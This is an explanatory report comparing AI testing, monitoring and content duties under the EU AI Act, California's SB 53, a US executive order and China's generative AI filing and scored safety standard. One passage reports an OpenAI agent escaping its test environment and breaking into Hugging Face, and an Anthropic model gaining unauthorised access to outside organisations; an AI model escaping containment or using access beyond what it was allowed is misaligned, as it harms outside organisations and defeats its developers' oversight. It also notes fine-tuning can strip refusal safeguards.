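# Testing, monitoring and content rules that national laws impose on AI developers

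## What these duties are and how laws impose them

Governments increasingly require companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) to test it before release, monitor it afterwards and keep certain content out of its output. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, takes its method from product-safety law. Under that method, a company shows before sale that its product meets the legal requirements, and authorities watch the market afterwards. China requires anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public to file a safety assessment with the internet regulator before launch. The United States has no federal statute on the development of the most capable models, so states such as California and New York have written their own laws.

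### Models, systems and services

A model is the part of an AI product that turns an input into an output. It consists of a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. A system is a model plus the parts that make it usable. A service is a system that an organisation runs and opens to users, such as a chatbot on a website.

According to the AI Act's preamble, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, "such as for example a user interface" (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*). The European Commission applies the same test to AI agents, a loosely defined class of products that act on a user's behalf. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks and go into many products) and usually counts as a system because it has an interface.

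These terms can mean different things in different laws. The word *model* suggests a representation of something, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that this fits current language models poorly, although regulators attach separate obligations to the term. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, according to the text in the legal archive AGORA (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This is nearly the AI Act's definition of an AI *system*. The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as a kind of "AI model" but never defines "AI model" itself.

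Suppose one company trains a general-purpose model, a software firm builds a CV-screening tool on it, and a supermarket chain uses the tool to sort job applicants. Under the definitions in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, an online copy of the amended Act, the company that trained the model is its "provider" and has the duties that apply to models. The software firm is the provider of the CV-screening system, and because recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive purposes, it will have the heavier duties for high-risk systems. The supermarket chain is a deployer, an organisation that uses the system in its work. A person who chats with a bot at home for private reasons is not a deployer.

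"Provider" means roughly the same as the everyday word "developer", but who counts as the provider depends on whose name is on the product. A company that pays someone else to build a system and markets it under its own trademark is the provider, even if it offers the system for free. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that it is less clear how much control the company must have had over the work. A developer that puts its own model into its own chatbot owes both sets of duties.

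Sometimes one rule sets different duties for providers and deployers. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban by marketing a system meant to make such images, or one that foreseeably and repeatably produces them and lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make such images.

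Where a very large social network or search engine builds an AI system into its service, the European Commission supervises the system. Under the official recitals on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Commission's assessment begins with the risk assessment and audit that the platform already owes under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind only model developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington policy institute CSIS. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have covered companies that supply computing power.

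### The six pieces of a duty

A legal duty of this kind has six parts. The trigger is the event or property that makes the duty apply. The required act is what the company must do, and the standard is how well it must do it. The record is the evidence of what the company did, the checker is whoever examines that evidence, and the sanction is the consequence of a breach.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, is a convenient example. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country. The developer in this example has yearly revenue above $500 million and a new model whose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, exceeds the statute's threshold.

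A company must publish a transparency report on its website no later than when it deploys a model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying, but lending it to an outside laboratory for evaluation does not count. The report must give the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A developer of this size must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage.

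The report has to meet few requirements. It must cover the listed items, and the company may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but no level of risk counts as failing. The developer must also publish and comply with its own safety framework, which says which severe risks it tests for and what it does about them. If the framework promises that outsiders will test whether its model can help with biological weapons before every release, and the company skips that test, it has broken state law, even though no state rule required that particular test.

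The published report serves as the record. A company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. No official approves the report before the model is released. California's Office of Emergency Services separately receives incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from the developer's internal use of its models. According to CSIS, legislators added a mandatory outside evaluator to the bill in July 2025 but removed it before final passage. Illinois kept one in its own law, S.B. 315.

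The state's Attorney General may seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

### Four ways to specify performance

The standard is the piece that gives legislators the most trouble, and they have filled it in four ways.

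A law can require a minimum test score. China's safety standard for generative AI services, for example, sets a minimum for the share of sampled outputs that contain none of 31 listed risks. Anyone with the same questions and marking rules can repeat the test. But setting a minimum score doesn't determine who writes the questions or who judges borderline answers, and passing doesn't show that a model will behave the same way when users phrase things differently. A developer who can guess the questions can also train the model to pass the test.

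A law can instead refer to the state of the art. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The requirement changes as the technology does, without an amendment. But it covers the quality of the test and does not set a result at which a model fails. It also does not specify which protocols qualify when laboratories use different ones.

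The developer may set the limit itself. The European Commission's *Article 9* takes this approach to high-risk systems, which must be tested against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to their purpose. The maker of the CV-screening tool might decide in advance that the tool may wrongly reject no more than 5 per cent of qualified applicants. Fixing the limit beforehand stops the firm from choosing one that fits its test results. However, the article does not set this figure, and it requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" without saying who judges it. California's version is looser still, since a developer may rewrite the thresholds in its framework at will, even when it is close to exceeding them, so long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.

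Finally, a law can require a process without requiring a particular result. Since July 2026, the EU's rule on AI literacy has worked this way. Companies previously had to *ensure*, to their best extent, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI knowledge. They now have to "support the development" of that knowledge, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The new text expressly states that companies do not have to guarantee any individual a particular level of knowledge. An employer that runs a suitable course therefore complies even if some staff learn little. An inspector can easily confirm that the course took place, but this does not show whether it was effective.

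Most provisions combine more than one kind of rule. Article 9 requires developers to find, estimate and reduce risks in a repeated cycle, but lets them set their own thresholds. The EU ban on non-consensual sexual images requires "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output. It is closest to a state-of-the-art rule, because an authority has to look outside the text of the law to decide what is adequate.

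### Which instruments bind, and how hard

A statute binds everyone within its scope, and a court can enforce it. The word "regulation" has two meanings. The AI Act is an EU regulation, and ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* describes the Act as "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States". It works like a statute in 27 countries without a vote in any national parliament. Elsewhere, a regulation is usually a rule that an agency makes under powers given by a statute, and it is binding only within those powers. For example, California's Office of Emergency Services may adopt regulations that let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting instead of the state's own.

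Companies do not have to follow technical standards, but those that follow a European harmonised standard are presumed to comply, so an authority with doubts has to show otherwise. A code of practice has less legal weight. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the EU's code for general-purpose models as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts, to help providers demonstrate compliance. Under Article 55, the makers of the most capable models may rely on the code only until a harmonised standard is published.

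An executive order binds officials. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners. By its own terms, the order cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing. Voluntary agreements have the least legal force. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreements that let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models by agreement.

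This ranking reflects legal force, not strictness. SB 53 is a statute but lets the developer choose its own thresholds, while a voluntary standard may prescribe an exact test.

A statute can make a voluntary instrument harder to refuse. A provider of one of the most capable models is free to reject the EU code, but if it doesn't follow a harmonised standard either, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

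A statute can also turn a company's promise into a legal obligation, as SB 53 does with safety frameworks. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing these frameworks voluntarily, but that some did not report consistently enough. CSIS sees this as part of a wider pattern in which modest state bills that mirrored industry practice became law, while more demanding ones failed.

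Enforcement can also create duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text of the July 2026 amendments, which let a company under investigation by the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor, offer commitments to correct the problem. The AI Office can make these commitments binding by decision and fine the company if it breaks them. A company may decline to answer an informal request for information, but it can be fined for a misleading answer.

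Pressure on developers to take part is harder to document. The law firm Taft forecasts in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* that taking part in the American framework "may become an industry norm". On 12 June 2026, ten days after the order, the federal government used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Developers are therefore deciding whether to volunteer when the government has compulsory powers and has recently used them, though this doesn't prove that they cooperate out of fear.

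### When each instrument applies

A law can enter into force long before its separate parts apply and people have to obey them. The AI Act is an extreme case, with parts that start to apply on dates from 2025 to 2030. The July 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, chiefly because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. The EU dates below follow the amended Act and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, and the American dates follow SB 53 and the executive order.

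| Date | Instrument | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | EU AI Act | Definitions, the first prohibitions and the AI literacy duty apply |
| 2 August 2025 | EU AI Act | Duties for providers of general-purpose models apply |
| 1 January 2026 | California SB 53 | Safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports become compulsory |
| 2 June 2026 | US Executive Order 14409 | Agencies get 60 days to design the voluntary access framework |
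| 27 July 2026 | EU Digital Omnibus on AI | The amendments to the AI Act enter into force |
| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act | The Act applies generally, including its transparency rules; enforcement against providers of general-purpose models begins |
| 2 December 2026 | EU AI Act | New bans on systems that make non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material apply; generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 must mark their output |
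| 1 January 2027 | California SB 53 | Yearly public reporting on incidents begins; first review of the statute's definitions is due |
| 2 August 2027 | EU AI Act | General-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | EU AI Act | Rules apply to high-risk systems used for listed sensitive purposes (formerly 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | EU AI Act | Rules apply to high-risk AI in regulated products (formerly 2 August 2027) |
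| 2 August 2030 | EU AI Act | Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply |

Providers of general-purpose models have owed their duties since August 2025, but the Commission had no power to fine them during the first year. The amended text postpones the duty to mark AI-generated content by four months, to December 2026, only for systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026, although some descriptions, including the Future of Privacy Forum's, present this as a general postponement. Newer systems had to comply from their first day on the market.

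A system already on the market when the high-risk rules begin to apply falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. According to the recitals on EUR-Lex, if one unit was lawfully sold before that date, every later unit of the same type and model is treated the same way. A firm that launches its CV-screening tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged to private employers without the assessment that a competitor launching in January 2028 must complete.

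## Which developers and models are covered

Whether a duty applies can depend on a system's purpose, how many people use it, how much computation was used to train it, the developer's revenue or the result of a capability test.

Rules based on a system's purpose apply to developers of any size. A three-person firm that sells a CV-screening tool will fall under the EU's high-risk rules, just as a large company will. China's filing duty depends on who uses the model, so a bank that runs a generative model only for its own staff does not have to file. General-purpose models have no single purpose, so legislators have mostly used training compute to decide which ones are covered.

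### Training compute

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", the category with the Act's heaviest duties for models. Basic duties, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy, start at about 10^23 operations, according to CSIS. California's threshold is 10^26, the same figure used in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and New York's final RAISE Act. South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the threshold to an implementing decree, whose published draft also used 10^26.

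Outsiders can estimate a model's compute from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Processing a token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards through the model to correct its errors takes about four more. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only these "active" parameters.

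Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly twice the EU's upper threshold and less than a fifth of California's. A model of this size would cross the upper EU threshold after about 8 trillion tokens and California's after about 83 trillion.

The formula covers the main training run but omits much of the computation used in reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. California's statutory definition, reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, counts that computation by adding the original run to any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" by the developer. A company that uses 6 × 10^25 operations to train a base model and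 another 5 × 10^25 to improve it therefore exceeds the threshold, although neither stage does so alone.

The AI Act and California's law seem to treat distillation differently. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. The AI Act's preamble counts the computation spent on generating this synthetic data, while California's definition does not mention it. An earlier version of New York's bill had a separate tier for distilled models that cost at least $5 million in compute, but legislators removed it.

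The EU's AI Office may also designate a model below the AI Act's threshold as posing systemic risk after weighing the factors in Annex XIII. These include benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its reach. The Act presumes that reach is high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The voluntary American framework also identifies its "covered frontier models" by capability, using a benchmark of cyber skills.

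In California, only the legislature can change which developers SB 53 covers. A draft of the bill would have let the Attorney General do so by regulation. In response to opposition, legislators replaced this power with a yearly report containing recommendations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

### Capable models below the line

Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to a statement by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. These models include some that advanced the frontier, and Kaplan wrote that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

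It matters whether this figure includes the later stages of training, because California's does. Anthropic has clarified that it does, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Another commenter on the post points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions and guesses that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models used more.

In California, the effect depends on whether a duty applies to the company or to the model. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or has started a run intended to exceed that number. The definition includes no end date for this status. If Anthropic has ever begun such a run, it is a frontier developer, whatever the size of its other models.

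But the main duties depend on whether a model is a frontier model. According to the National Law Review, a company must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The safety framework and the summaries of risk from internal use also concern frontier models. A Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations therefore needs no Californian transparency report, even if it outperforms every model that needs one. Anthropic publishes detailed safety reports on its models anyway, but it could stop doing so for models below that threshold without breaching this duty.

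Kaplan's statement matters less in the EU, where any of these models that used more than 10^25 operations is still above the threshold, and the AI Office could designate the others. It is unclear from the statement how many models fall into each group, because Anthropic wrote only that many used "considerably less" than 10^26.

The law firm Orrick, in its briefing *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), expected California's law to cover more models over time because better computing technology and continued investment could push them over the threshold. That may still happen with the largest training runs. But better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold increasingly identifies the models trained with the most compute, which are not necessarily the most capable.

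California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the law's limited scope but argues that the law's value depends partly on whether the state keeps its definition of "frontier" up to date.

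In its first review of the definitions, due by 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Companies can predict how much compute they will use because they plan their training runs, but outsiders will have trouble verifying the amount if Kaplan is right about public estimates.

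Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would bring many more models under the law. According to CSIS, in May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. These are also outside estimates, so the true numbers may differ.

A more radical option is to drop the size test for some duties. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presents recommendations for the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies and for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. SB 53 stays as it is until the legislature acts.

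### Revenue and spending

Under California's second test, a frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates are included, a high-revenue parent company can't avoid the threshold by placing its model in a subsidiary with no sales.

In the statute, this defines a second tier of developers with extra duties, although CSIS describes it as a condition for being covered at all. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations is still a frontier developer and must publish a basic transparency report. It does not have to publish a safety framework or summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk.

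The revenue test was meant to spare smaller start-ups, according to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The threshold began at $100 million, and legislators later raised it to $500 million as one of several concessions to opponents. Revenue is easy to check and a fair guide to which developers can afford lawyers and evaluators, but it is a poor measure of danger because a well-funded laboratory can build a very capable model before it sells anything.

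Michigan's H.B. 4668, which is still a bill, would cover a developer that spent more than $5 million on a model's compute and more than $100 million on developing models over the previous 12 months. CSIS suggests that the drafters had DeepSeek-R1 in mind, a Chinese model that reportedly cost only $6 million. The yearly total is meant to include spending on the experiments that lead up to a cheap final training run. However, a company's accounts must then show which computing costs belong to which model, and the price of the same computation keeps changing.

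### Modified and open-weight models

Many companies fine-tune someone else's model, which means training it further on their own data. Developers make this possible by releasing a model's weights, its trained parameters, for anyone to download.

California's definitions appear to leave out most of these companies. A fine-tuned copy of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations might seem to be a *frontier model*, because the computing power counted for a model includes the original training run. But a *frontier developer* must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power to train the model, and a firm that adds a little training to a downloaded model has not done so.

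Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Its duties then cover only what it changed. For the model trained with 1.8 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 6 × 10^24 operations, or about 5 trillion further tokens. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^21 operations, one five-thousandth of the threshold.

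This exempts ordinary customers, but compute is a weak measure of how much a modification matters. Since 2023, researchers have shown that a small amount of fine-tuning can remove much of a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. A modification far too small to trigger the EU rule can therefore undo safeguards that the original developer had to test. Changing the purpose can also create duties, even without further training, as with the CV-screening tool.

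Developers that release open-weight models can have fewer duties under the EU's AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the law does not cover free and open-source AI *systems* unless they are high-risk, fall under a prohibition or have transparency duties. Providers of open-source *models* are exempt from some documentation duties but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

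California makes no exception for open weights, so the transparency report is due by the day of release.

The table applies these rules to four cases, assuming that each original model is on the EU market.

| Case | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Large company, one run of 1.8 × 10^25 | Systemic-risk duties | No transparency report for this model |
| Start-up with $50 million revenue, one run of 1.2 × 10^26 | Systemic-risk duties | Basic transparency report, no safety framework |
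| Large company, 6 × 10^25 run plus 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning | Systemic-risk duties | Full report and safety framework |
| Firm that adds 10^22 of fine-tuning to another company's 1.2 × 10^26 open-weight model | Not the provider of a new model | Not a frontier developer |

### The EU exemption for research before release

The AI Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. A separate exemption covers systems and models built and used solely for scientific research, so it would not cover a commercial product in testing.

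The pre-release exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. If the CV-screening firm wants to try its tool on actual applicants before selling it, it must first send a plan to the national authority. Where national law allows tacit approval, the plan counts as approved if the authority does not answer within 30 days.

The exemption became a practical problem in summer 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. The AI Office had found that the documents they supplied voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and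 Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report.

The companies' case depends on definitions. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese commentary by Zhang Ying, explains how three of them combine. A "general-purpose AI model" excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A "provider" is someone who places a model on the market, and "placing on the market" means first making it available in the EU. On this reading, an unreleased model under test has no legal provider, so nobody has a duty to evaluate it, secure it or report its incidents. Zhang considers this a structural gap left by legislators who were thinking of finished models.

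The limit for real-world testing helps the Commission less than it appears to. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI *system* "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory or simulated environment to gather data. An agent that breaks out of a simulation does reach the real world, but its developer had not planned a trial there.

The Commission says publicly that its rules apply. Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said in Dublin on 14 October that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests cover external evaluation, the monitoring of use, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

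Textual arguments also support this side. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", a word that would add little if duties began only at release. The exemption also ends when a model reaches the market, so it does not protect a company that runs a dangerous test on a model it already sells. Both companies are undoubtedly providers of other models, which gives the AI Office grounds to ask how they manage risk.

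The companies' reading is stronger for a model that never reaches the market. The exemption depends on timing, and its wording makes no exception for harm to outsiders. The testing must still comply with other EU law, as the same paragraph requires, and with national laws against hacking. The Commission's position is considerably stronger for a model that was already on sale or went on sale later.

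No ruling has settled the matter. The Commission could open formal proceedings in December 2026, though the decision may be delayed until January, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting.

American state laws apply somewhat earlier in development. In California, a developer counts as a frontier developer from the training run onward. Its summaries of risk from internal use, which are confidential according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*, are required whether or not it releases the model. Development is also one of the triggers for Illinois's law, according to Zhang. These laws still require the main public disclosures only at deployment.

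## China's scored safety test and filing before launch

Chinese law requires companies to file generative AI services before launch, and a technical standard sets pass marks for their safety. The filing requirement is in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued with six other government bodies. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023. The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended, not compulsory, but one of its stated purposes is to support filing.

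The scholars Zou and Zhang write that the Measures focus particularly on the safety of information content. The standard has the same focus, and its scored tests measure the content of a model's output far more than what the model could help someone do.

### Who has to file

The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They exclude research and internal tools that the public cannot use. The filing duty covers only those public services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which could describe almost any public chatbot.

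Zhu and Lü (2026), in *企业AI备案了吗*, a guide from the law firm Jincheng Tongda, explain that a company normally has to file if it trains its own model or runs an unfiled open-source model on its own servers. If its app only calls a model that another company has filed, it has the lighter duty of registering the app with the local internet office. A travel agency that connects its app to a filed chatbot, for example, still has to register the app. According to Zhu and Lü, many firms assume they have no duty in such cases, but local inspectors have rejected that assumption.

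The agency's position is less certain if it fine-tunes the model. Writing prompts or connecting the model to company documents does not normally change the app's status, but substantial retraining can turn an app that needs registration into a service that needs filing. No published rule specifies how much retraining is enough. Zhu and Lü would look at whether the weights changed, whether the model's abilities changed materially and who controls the model. This approach could catch small modifications that the EU's compute threshold misses, but it would leave companies unsure in advance whether they need to file.

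Some products need another filing for their algorithms. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a "dual filing" requirement, in which the algorithm is filed with the central regulator and the generative AI service with the regulator's provincial office.

By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filing for 1,245 services and registration for 955 apps or functions, according to the regulator's latest notice on filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The earlier figures below come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and Zhu and Lü.

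| Date | Services filed | Apps or functions registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations rose from about 24 a month in the first four months of 2026 to about 71 a month in the next six. In April the regulator began a national campaign against misuse of AI, and failure to file or register was one of its first targets. The campaign probably pushed some app makers to register, although the number of AI products was growing quickly anyway.

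### The risks and the question banks

The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), lists 31 risks in five groups and sets the minimum number of test questions and keywords that a provider should prepare for each risk.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Questions per risk | Keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
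| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography | 50 | 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 | 100 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 | No minimum |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, breaches of privacy | 20 | No minimum |
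| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate content, content that cannot help the user | 20 | No minimum |

The last group mainly concerns services such as medical information, psychological counselling and finance.

Before running the test, the provider assembles a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates at least once a week. The keywords help to filter training data, check outputs and detect prohibited requests from users.

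The provider must keep a main bank of at least 2,000 questions and update it at least monthly. The questions must cover every language the service supports and every medium it produces, such as text and images. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130 questions, so the provider decides how to distribute the other 870. The provider also writes the procedure for deciding whether an answer contains one of the risks.

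Two more banks, of at least 500 questions each, test when the model refuses to answer. One contains questions it must refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. The other contains questions it must answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, "heroic martyrs", gender, age and health. A model therefore can't pass by refusing every question about Chinese politics, but its answers still must not harm the national image or incite subversion.

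The standard also covers training data. A provider must sample each source, such as a website, data supplier or open dataset, before collecting data from it, and sample the data again afterwards. If more than 5 per cent of the sampled content is "illegal and unhealthy", a term that mainly covers the first four groups of risks, the provider may not use any of the source, including its acceptable content. Otherwise, the provider may use the source but must filter its data before training.

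### The pass marks

With the materials ready, the assessor draws random samples and compares the results with these marks:

| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data, judged by people | 4,000 items for each medium | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, judged by software | 10% of the data for each medium | At least 98% acceptable |
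| Model output, judged by people | 1,000 questions | Qualified rate of at least 90% |
| Model output, judged by software | 1,000 questions | Qualified rate of at least 90% |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

A model that refused every question would score very well on the qualified rate, the share of outputs free of the listed risks, but it would fail the test by exceeding the limit on wrong refusals.

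A 90 per cent pass mark allows 100 bad answers in 1,000. The rate in ordinary use should be lower, because the questions are supposed to provoke bad answers and the mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filter in the finished service blocks or changes it.

The 90 per cent threshold and the 5 per cent limit on sources carry more legal weight because they are in the standard's main text. The refusal thresholds and the sizes of the question banks and samples are in an appendix "for reference", so a provider could argue that another method also meets the standard.

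### What a 1,000-question check can prove

Suppose that a model's true qualified rate is 88 per cent, so it ought to fail. It passes if at least 900 of its 1,000 sampled answers are acceptable. If the answers are independent of one another, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(1000, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(1000 − k), for k from 900 to 1,000

Here p is the true qualified rate, k is the number of acceptable answers, and C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 1,000. The table gives the results.

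| True qualified rate | Chance of passing one check | Chance of passing at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | 24% |
| 89% | 17% | 84% |
| 90% | 53% | Over 99% |
| 92% | 99% | Over 99% |

A single check is therefore good at separating an 88 per cent model from a 92 per cent one, but it is of little use for a model very close to the pass mark. Repeated attempts make the check much weaker, because the 88 per cent model has about a one-in-four chance of passing at least once in ten independent tries. The standard sets no limit on the number of attempts, so a provider could keep drawing new samples and report the best result.

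Luck matters less when the question bank is small. If the bank has 2,000 questions and the model always answers each one the same way, a sample of 1,000 covers half the bank. A model that answers 88 per cent of the bank acceptably then passes only about 0.4 per cent of the time. However, the result only shows how the model handles that bank, and users will ask other questions.

The refusal tests use smaller samples, so chance affects their results more. A model that refuses 93 per cent of the questions it should, when the pass mark is 95 per cent, still passes about one time in ten.

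The standard sets no separate mark for each risk, so a model can also score well overall while failing every question on one subject. If 50 questions in a bank of 2,000 cover the promotion of terrorism, a model that failed only those 50 would have a qualified rate of 97.5 per cent. It could fail every question on four risks with 50 questions each and still reach 90 per cent.

Marking errors can be larger than sampling errors. For a model near the pass mark, the typical sampling error is about one percentage point. In September 2026 the Shanghai Information Security Testing, Evaluation and Certification Center launched an automated testing platform that it says judges prohibited outputs with at least 95 per cent accuracy. A tool that misjudges 5 per cent of all answers could give a score of 90 per cent to a model with a true rate of 85 per cent, if every mistake lets a bad answer through,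 or 95 per cent, if every mistake rejects a good one. The standard's separate check by human assessors can expose such a bias, unless the assessors share it.

### What officials receive and check

According to Zhu and Lü, a company making a filing usually has to explain where the model comes from, what data it was trained on, what the service can do and how the company controls content and other risks. A registration mainly covers who runs the app, which filed model it calls and how the operator meets its own safety responsibilities.

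The standard's forerunner, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), describes the evidence in more detail. This technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee required providers to submit an assessment report when they filed. The provider or an outside assessor marked each provision "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable" and attached evidence. If the provider did the assessment itself, the report needed the signatures of its legal representative and of the people responsible for the safety assessment and for its legal part. One person could sign in two of these roles.

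A report could also conclude that the service only partly met the requirements. The provider then had to explain each failure, and either prove that another measure worked equally well or describe its plan to comply. The document did not require the regulator to reject such a filing, so missing a pass mark did not automatically block a launch.

Officials can run the test themselves, because the 2025 standard is also meant as a reference for authorities and outside evaluators. Its appendix describes how an examiner goes through records, interviews staff and types questions into the service. It does not give officials their own question bank or require them to repeat the provider's test before accepting a filing. The regulator's November 2026 notice gives the number of completed filings but no scores or failures, so outsiders can't calculate how often the test stops an unsafe service.

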